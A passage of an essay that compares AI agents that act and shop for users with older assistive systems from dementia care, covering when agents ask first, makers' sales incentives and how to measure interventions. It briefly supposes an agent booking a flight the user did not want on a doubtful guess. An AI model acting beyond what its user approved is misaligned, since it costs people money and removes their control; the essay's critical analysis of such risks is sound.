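Other differences favour the newer assistants. Most of their users can understand a question, answer it and change a setting, so asking is easier and more reliable than it was at the sink. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can choose what the Dot does alone and pause it at any time. Because users can do these things, an agent has less excuse for acting on a doubtful guess without asking.

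The maker's interests differ too, because an agent's maker might earn something from each sale, while a stove guard's maker earns nothing from each shut-off. News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* reproduces a news report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 2% fee on sales made through an earlier research tool. On the Lisbon flight, that fee would be £2.80 whether or not the woman wanted to go. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) quotes Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on monetization and payments, as saying of people who find something they are excited to buy, "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint". Meta, which makes its money from advertising, has promised to keep what users tell Muse out of its advertising systems, but the promise doesn't cover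 how Muse chooses which shops to suggest. Makers also have a reason for restraint, since people who get unwanted flights cancel their subscriptions.

One argument for treating the older work as a useful precedent is that its mistakes are recurring. Silence is still ambiguous, people still approve things out of habit, and systems that watch for rare needs still raise many false alarms. Researchers in dementia care also learned to measure things that a software company could easily overlook, such as what people can do once the help stops.

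Someone could object that assistive systems are too narrow a precedent because the trials were tiny, a caregiver usually chose the task, and COACH could not turn on the tap, much less do anything as harmful as emptying a bank account. They could argue that human agents such as secretaries and travel agents are better precedents because, like AI assistants, they act for people whose plans change and deal with outsiders on their behalf.

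The second view is right that thresholds and error rates from a handwashing system in Toronto shouldn't determine when an agent may send an email. The methods transfer better because they don't depend on the task. A company can count false and missed interventions separately, record refusals as their own category, and test how users do without the agent. But it also has to ask what each action commits the user to, a question that hardly arose when the most a system could do was play a video about using soap.
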